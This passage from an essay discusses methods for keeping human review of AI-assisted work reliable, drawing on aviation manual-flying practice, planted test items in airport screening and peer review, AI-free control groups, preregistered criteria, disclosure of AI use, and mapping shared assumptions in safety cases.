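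Some mistakes by specialists would distort the estimate of the AI's accuracy much more than others. Suppose the AI answers 70% of four-option questions correctly. If specialists wrongly rule out the right answer 5% of the time when asked about it, the estimate falls only to 67%. But if the AI's explanation persuades them to agree half the time when it wrongly chooses the option they are checking, the estimate rises to 84%. Specialists should therefore judge each question before seeing the AI's answer.

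The method wouldn't help with the analyst's yes-or-no question, since anyone who can rule out "yes" already knows the answer is "no". It could help if she asked why two studies of start times disagree. A statistician might rule out chance, and a sleep researcher might rule out a difference in how long the students slept. The organisers would first have to list the possible explanations, and might leave out the right one.

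The specialists would spend much of their time saying "not my field", which is dull and earns little credit. To save time, organisers might send each question to the specialist who seems most relevant, but then the choice would no longer be random, as the formula requires.

### Flying by hand

Airlines have worried for much longer than most professions that automation could weaken skills. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions allowed. It had found an increase in manual flying errors and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

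*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a study of sixteen airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

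The study had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. The evidence for manual flying also comes mainly from accidents, flight records and simulators, rather than from trials comparing airlines with different rules. But the study suggests that a community should choose carefully which skills to practise. An analyst who typed her own briefing from the assistant's notes would be practising the part she is least likely to forget. She would do better to choose the studies and judge their weaknesses herself.

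### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb, which makes a bomb easier to miss. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking the work of a very good assistant is in a similar position, because the assistant's errors are rare.

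Many airports use software that inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was false and records the result. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and gives managers a detection rate that they couldn't get from real bombs, which are too rare. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) support this kind of practice, since short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again.

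A good score on false images doesn't mean a checkpoint is secure. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered searches of people as well as bags, so they show that the software measured only one part of the job, not that it failed. Screeners may also learn to recognise the false images if the library is small.

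*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) describes a test in which about 600 reviewers for a medical journal were sent papers with nine major errors planted in each. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine, and short training courses made little difference. These results provide a baseline from before AI. A journal could repeat the test with new papers of similar difficulty to see whether reviewers with AI find more errors.

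Planted errors can also show how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch *s* of *S* planted errors and find *n* real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

n × S ÷ s

Suppose an office plants 20 errors in its briefings, and reviewers catch 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If reviewers catch real errors at the same 60% rate, there were 50 and they missed 20. But if real errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were 100 and they missed 70. The office should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes that reviewers missed and specialists later found.

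Both aviation practices would need changes to work elsewhere:

| Field | Practice without the tool | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Doctors read randomly chosen scans before the software does, and a second reading protects the patient | Old scans with confirmed disease, which the software removes before anyone acts on them |
| Software | Programmers find the cause of some bugs by hand | Faulty changes in a test copy that never reaches users |
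| Research | Reviewers judge some papers before using AI | Invented papers that the editor knows about and later withdraws |

Reviewers should agree in advance to be tested with deliberately flawed submissions, but they should not know when the tests will happen. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux operating system suspended contributions from the University of Minnesota, where researchers had secretly submitted flawed code to see whether reviewers would catch it. The experiment took up the maintainers' time without their consent.

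### Keeping a group or a period without AI

A profession can keep some work free of AI to learn what AI has changed. A medical college might assign a few trainees at random to learn without AI for a year, or an office might have every analyst work without it for one week each quarter.

A single office is usually too small to learn much this way. Suppose people without AI catch 60% of planted errors, and a profession wants an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate among people who use it. Each group needs to review nearly 100 planted errors if the true rate with AI is 40%, and nearly 400 if it is 50%. Twenty offices could reach 400 if each contributed 20 errors per group.

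A period reserved for work without AI is easier to arrange but harder to interpret. If the office always chose a quiet week in August, its unaided work would look better than it should. People who have relied on AI all year also can't show how someone who never used it would do. The profession needs people who have worked without AI throughout to show that, and METR's trouble in recruiting developers suggests that few will volunteer.

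People in the reserved group work more slowly and may fall behind their colleagues. Employers should pay them for the extra time and leave their output out of promotion decisions. Patients or clients could also suffer if the AI is better, so a hospital would need to stop the comparison once the harm was clear. The arrangement doesn't work if people in the reserved group use AI anyway, as many of the ICML reviewers did despite the ban. An anonymous survey would at least show how often this happens.

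### Fixing the criteria in advance

Buzzard published his four tests before Alpöge released his proof, so he couldn't have relaxed them after seeing it. The analyst's office could likewise decide, before it opens the assistant, what a summary must contain and which errors would make it unacceptable.

Medicine offers some evidence that preregistration helps maintain standards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance. Other changes over the same years may explain part of the drop, but registration made it harder for researchers to choose whichever measure looked best.

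Registration can also become a formality if nobody compares the plan with the result. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. The journals published only 23 of the letters. Vague criteria cause the same problem even when everyone follows the rules, because almost any briefing can meet a requirement to be "well supported".

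A valid objection to fixing criteria early is that people often can't tell what they want until they have seen some output, as the programmers who graded lists from tweets discovered. An office could settle its criteria on a practice batch of briefings and then apply them to a new one. If it later wants to change a rule, it should record the reason and regrade some old briefings under the new rule. Writing the criteria and regrading both take staff time.

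### Disclosing which tools did what

Rubinstein discloses that he ran his Lean check with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model helped find the proof. The apparent circularity matters little here because the kernels, not Claude, determined whether the proof was valid, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the check. He also names the three AI tools that helped write his guide to the proof. That disclosure matters more because no kernel checks an explanation in English.

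A useful disclosure of AI use lets readers work out whether the checks were independent. "AI was used in preparing this report" gives them almost no information. The analyst could instead write that the assistant chose the twelve studies, that she read four of them in full, and that her colleague reviewed the draft with the same assistant. Readers would then know to give the colleague's approval little weight, and that nobody had searched for missing studies.

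*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. If only some authors disclose their AI use, they will look worse than authors who used the same tools without saying so. A journal can reduce this penalty by asking every author and reviewer the same specific questions and withholding the answers from whoever scores the paper until they have submitted their scores.

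Readers may not know what to do with a disclosure that AI was used. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this problem with financial conflicts of interest. People guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. When advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Something similar could happen if a briefing's author felt less responsible for errors after admitting to using AI. Disclosure would do more good if it led to action, such as sending any conclusion that hasn't been independently checked to a specialist.

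### Mapping shared assumptions

A dozen studies of a claim, such as the claim that an AI agent is safe, can look like a dozen separate reasons to believe it even when most of them depend on the same assumption. A community can map these dependencies so that readers can see them. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) does this for Alpöge's proof. It divides the argument into 14 components, shows which depend on which, and marks the links that someone has checked separately.

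Each step in a formal proof is either valid or invalid. When evidence is uncertain, engineers sometimes use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each circle is a claim and each arrow shows that the probability of one claim depends on another. They use these networks in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, is safe enough to use.

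Suppose an analyst is assessing the claim that later school start times raise marks. She has twelve studies that all found higher marks after later start times, and nine of them use the same exam database. She starts at even odds. If the database is sound, each study had a 75% chance of this result if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the database is faulty, each of the nine studies had a 75% chance of this result whether or not the claim is true. Before seeing the results, she thought there was a 20% chance that the database was faulty. Treating all twelve studies as independent would make her 99% confident in the claim. If she accounts for the possible fault in the shared database, she should be 94% confident.

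The map is more useful for deciding what to check. Her confidence would fall only to 91% if she discovered that one of the three other studies was worthless, but to 77% if she discovered that the database was faulty. She should therefore spend her time on the database, even though a reviewer who read the twelve studies one by one might never look at it.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied a small network of this kind in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*. The network combined two arguments for a system's safety, one from testing and one from verifying the software. In a plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. But they found cases in which wholly favourable evidence from the second argument lowered confidence overall. This can happen when a favourable result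 casts doubt on the method that produced it, as when a reviewer finds so few errors that he probably can't recognise them.

The numbers in these maps are often guesses. The 20% for a faulty database is the analyst's opinion, but a diagram can make it look like a measurement, so she should try other values. At 5% her confidence in the claim would be 98%, and at 50% it would be 87%, so her conclusion would hold either way. A missing assumption is more dangerous because changing the numbers won't reveal it. If she asked the assistant to draw the map, it would probably leave out whatever it had missed when it wrote the summary.

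The people who want a conclusion accepted usually pay for the map of its assumptions, so they have a reason to make it reassuring. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A community could guard against this by paying someone outside the project to look for assumptions missing from the map, and by judging that person on what they find.
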